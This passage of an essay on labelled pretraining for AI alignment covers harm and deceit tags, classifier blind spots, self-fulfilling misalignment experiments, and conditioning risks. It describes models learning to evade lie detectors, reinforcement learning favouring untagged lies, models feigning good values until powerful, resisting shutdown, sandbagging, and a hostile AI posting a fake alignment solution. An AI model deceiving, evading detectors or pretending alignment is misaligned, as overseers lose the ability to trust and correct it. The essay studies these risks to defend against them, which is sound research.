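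A developer who runs the model can keep the label fixed by blocking a reserved token, but can't enforce the block after releasing the weights. Even on the developer's own servers, some tags will have legitimate uses. A crime novelist needs convincing villains, and Dearnaley wants operators to be able to allow some tags in one product and block them in another. The more uses a tag has, the more people will need permission to switch it on. Hubinger and colleagues warn that a careless user could easily get around this kind of safeguard. Developers could permanently block the most dangerous tags in public products, but the models would then write less convincing villains.

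### Lies that the classifier misses

A classifier can only tag the deceit it detects, but Dearnaley argues that labelling old text is much easier than catching a capable model in a lie. The writers were not trying to fool this classifier, and most of them wrote before it existed.

Research on post-training gives this reply some support. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) found that training with a lie detector made some models honest but taught others to evade the detector. Honesty was more likely when the detector was more accurate, when the model explored less during training, and when training pulled the model more strongly towards an honest reference model. In labelled pretraining, the model learns from a fixed set of texts and doesn't explore, so it can't search for lies that go undetected.

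But the classifier's mistakes still matter. Suppose that in some context a share d of the likely next sentences are lies, and that the classifier tags a share r of all lies and never tags an honest sentence. A perfectly trained model gives the tag a probability of d × r. If the developer blocks the tag, the share of lies among the sentences that remain is

d(1 − r) / (1 − d × r)

| Share of lies the classifier tags | Lies left when 1% would be lies | When 50% would be lies | When 90% would be lies |
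|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.2% | 17% | 64% |
| 95% | 0.05% | 5% | 31% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 1% | 8% |

Blocking the tag therefore works best where lies are already rare. In a context where nearly every writer would lie, such as the middle of a con artist's script, most of the untagged text will still be lies if the classifier misses one lie in five.

The developer can do better by treating a high probability of the tag as a warning. In the worst case in the table, that probability is 72% before the developer blocks the tag, which is an obvious sign of trouble. Dearnaley recommends monitoring the probability for each token, and suggests that software might end a conversation if an unwanted tag becomes likely.

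The block and the alarm both fail if the classifier consistently misses one kind of lie. If it never recognises polished financial fraud, for example, the model will learn that such writing comes without a tag, just like honest writing, and the tag's probability will stay near zero during a fraudulent answer. Dearnaley suggests examining a sample of the classifier's output to find what it misses, but the same lies may fool a reviewer.

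Later events could provide better labels. Developers could tag company reports that a court found fraudulent, or papers that journals retracted for invented data, even if the text is convincing. This would still miss liars who haven't been caught, who may be the most skilful.

Dearnaley also acknowledges that someone has to list the unwanted traits in advance, and that the method probably won't fully cover a superhuman system that invents new kinds of misconduct. Some conduct that worries safety researchers, such as resisting shutdown or deliberately failing a test of dangerous abilities, has few close human parallels. Most text about such conduct is fiction and speculation about AI, so it matters what models learn from that text.

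### What models learn from text about AI

Models might behave badly because they have read that AI systems do, a possibility researchers call self-fulfilling misalignment. *Alignment Pretraining* reports the first controlled test of this idea in pretraining. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens and varied only the text about AI. For two of the models, about 1% of the training data was made-up articles, stories and papers about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems made the safe choice in one model's documents and the unsafe choice in the other's.

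Each test question offered one safe and one unsafe action. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The table shows how often each base model chose the unsafe action. The researchers generated the added documents from the first group of questions but not from the second, which they based on a textbook.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Questions used to generate documents | Textbook questions |
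|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary amount, plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary amount, plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had a large effect, which carried over to the textbook questions. The evidence that bad examples cause harm is much weaker. The added stories of misconduct only moved the model from slightly below chance (50%) to about chance, and they made no difference on the textbook questions. Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, called self-fulfilling misalignment "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

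Much of the benefit remained after post-training. When prompted to give helpful, honest and harmless answers, the ordinary model chose the unsafe action 34% of the time, while the model trained on good examples chose it 9% of the time. The safety data in post-training mostly concerned toxic text and dangerous requests from users, not AI systems seeking power. More relevant data might have helped the ordinary model perform as well as the other.

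After post-training, the model trained on bad examples was safer than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest the same explanation as for the 4chan experiments, that early exposure to bad behaviour can make it easier to correct. The result fits poorly with the theory of self-fulfilling misalignment, but it is encouraging for a method that keeps such text and labels it.

The good examples lowered average ability by two to four percentage points. Their effect survived further training on harmless tasks, but they did not protect the models against emergent misalignment. The researchers trained each version only once, and a model's choice between two written options is weak evidence of how it would act with real tools on a long task.

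Starting early helped less than one might expect. Adding about 500 million tokens of good examples at the end of base-model training brought the rate of unsafe choices after post-training to 15.2%, and spreading about ten times as many throughout training brought it to 13.2%. Dearnaley credits Korbak and colleagues' early labelling with roughly a tenfold advantage over later correction, but in their results for personal data the two approaches' scores differ by less than a factor of two. Researchers who propose starting at "Token Zero", as the subtitle of *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) puts it, should show that this beats a much smaller addition late in training.

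### Labelling stories about AI instead of removing them

All of the models in the table learned from a different mix of text, and none were trained with labels. Alexander Turner's *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (TurnTrout, 2025) helped popularise concern over training on text about misaligned AI. Labelling that text is one of the remedies under discussion.

A developer would put a tag before each passage in which an AI system deceives or harms people, then block the model from writing that tag when it is in use. The model could still learn what misaligned AI might do, and it would need this knowledge to help with safety research or detect a flaw in its own training. It would also learn that such behaviour follows the blocked tag. However, the tag could link every story of AI misconduct to a single trigger, much like the backdoors in the fine-tuning experiments.

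Nobody appears to have tested this directly. The closest experiment, in *Alignment Pretraining*, used a new token as the name of a fictional character. The researchers added 28,872 stories in which this character behaved well, then told the model that it was the character. It chose the unsafe action less often than the ordinary model did. But the researchers had also removed most other text about AI from this model's training data, and in the main experiment that alone reduced unsafe choices, so it is unclear how much the token contributed. The stories were also far less effective than the documents written for specific dilemmas, perhaps because they were mostly plot and scenery.

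The three-model test suggested for harm tags would also work here. The tags would go on accounts of badly behaved AI, and a fourth model would be trained without those accounts.

### Whether the separation survives further training

Small models with harm tags stayed fairly safe after harmless fine-tuning but not after harmful fine-tuning. The post-training in *Alignment Pretraining* was also simpler than what leading developers use. It did not include reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, where a model tries many approaches and training strengthens the ones that succeed.

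This kind of training could undermine a deceit tag. Suppose a false report of success sometimes earns a reward, and the developer blocks the tag during training. The model then finds it harder to write lies that make the tag likely, but other lies still earn the reward, so training reinforces lies that the model doesn't associate with the tag. This brings back the exploration that labelled pretraining avoided. For the same reason, Dearnaley warns against using the classifier's verdicts as a reward, but blocking the tag could create similar pressure unintentionally. Keeping the model close to its pretrained version should help, as it did in the lie-detector experiments. Hubinger and colleagues list as a related open question whether reinforcement learning changes the labels that a model predicts.

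Anthropic's 2026 research suggests that some alignment training carries over broadly to new situations, while other training may change behaviour only in narrow contexts. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (May 2026) trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and the models' own misconduct on a test of fictional dilemmas fell almost to zero. Training on stories about well-behaved AI also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, which explains how Anthropic wants Claude to act and why. Training on cases that resembled the test improved results on the test but not in separate audits.

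It is unclear which of these cases labelled pretraining would resemble. A tag is a verdict on a sentence without reasons, whereas the successful Claude training included advice and explanations. But tags throughout a web corpus would cover far more situations than a typical fine-tuning set. Developers could combine both advantages by adding a short explanation to some tagged passages.

Greater capability creates a further problem, because a model might behave well in training for either of two reasons. It might have the values its developers intended, or it might be pretending until it has more power. By Bayes' rule,

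odds after training = odds before training × p(training data | good values) / p(training data | pretence)

If the pretence is perfect, both explanations predict the same behaviour, so the final ratio is 1 and no amount of such data changes the odds.

Labels could help align more capable models because they can add information that a passage does not contain. In a novel, a servant may seem loyal for 20 chapters before betraying the family. A labeller who knows the ending can tag the servant's lies from the first chapter, which gives the model practice at telling pretended loyalty from real loyalty before the behaviour differs. It is not yet known whether a model would apply that distinction to its own conduct.

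*Alignment Pretraining* offers another reply. A model that enters post-training with values close to the intended ones may be less likely to acquire bad goals and then hide them. The paper's models were too weak to test this.

### What an unusual label implies

Hubinger and colleagues identify a problem that would remain even if every training label were correct. They compare a language model's training data to the view from a camera. The model has learned to predict what the camera will show, so when given a label, it has to infer what kind of world would produce a document with that label.

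Source labels make it easier for a model to infer what kind of document it is reading. Someone who wants a serious research paper might prompt the model with the title "The Definitive Alignment Textbook", but a document with that title could well be an April Fool's joke. Adding a web address and a date makes the joke less likely. Hubinger and colleagues suggest putting this metadata at random points in the training text, between special tokens, so that developers can also check at any point which source the model predicts. They advise developers never to mislabel training text on purpose, and to make this policy obvious to the model, so that it is unlikely to treat a label as false. A false label in a prompt should do no harm, provided the model has learned to predict only its training data.

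Labels can cause problems when they describe text that people are very unlikely to write. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an exceptionally strong game of chess. In 1990, the players would probably have been human grandmasters, but by 2022 they would almost certainly have been computers. Similarly, a model asked for brilliant work may predict what an AI would write, and that AI may not be trustworthy.

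Suppose a developer asks a model for a complete solution to the problem of aligning AI, and labels the request with a respected research forum and next year's date. Suppose also that the model puts the chance of people publishing such a solution by then at one in a million, the chance that a hostile, superhuman AI already exists in secret at one in 10,000, and the chance that such an AI would post a convincing fake at one in ten.

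| Explanation for the document | Probability |
|---|---|
| People solved the problem | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| A hostile AI wrote a fake | 1/10,000 × 1/10 = 1 in 100,000 |

The fake is ten times as likely as the real solution, so a good predictor would usually output its prediction of what a manipulative AI would write. The respectable label doesn't prevent this, since a hostile AI would try to publish its work on a respected site. Even a model that isn't superhuman could cause harm this way, just as a clever person doing their best to imitate a scheming machine shouldn't be trusted.

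Dearnaley's essay suggests labelling training documents with the writer's estimated IQ, then asking a future model for text by someone with an IQ between 175 and 180. Hardly any training text would carry that label, so the model would have little evidence of whether it indicated a gifted scientist, a fictional genius, an AI or a classifier error.

The worry applies much less to common labels. Korbak and colleagues' "good" token appeared before a large share of their training sentences, so its presence doesn't call for a strange explanation. It is also uncertain whether real models reason this way. As evidence that they do, Hubinger and colleagues show an essay by a version of GPT-3.5 that ended by attributing itself to "an AI writer", but they note that post-training might have caused this. They are also unsure whether a model remains a predictor of documents after reinforcement learning.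 If it does not, the danger of it predicting a hostile author may be smaller, but there is also less reason to expect labels from pretraining to keep working.

Developers could tag all AI-written text in the training data and then ask the model for text without the tag. This requires them to identify AI-written text reliably. Hubinger and colleagues also point out that a hostile AI could persuade people to write what it wanted. Their more dependable solution is to ask only for work that people could plausibly have produced. They conclude that careful conditioning can't align systems of unlimited ability, and Dearnaley expects tags alone to work only up to about human level. Both proposals would use models within those limits to speed up research on aligning stronger ones.
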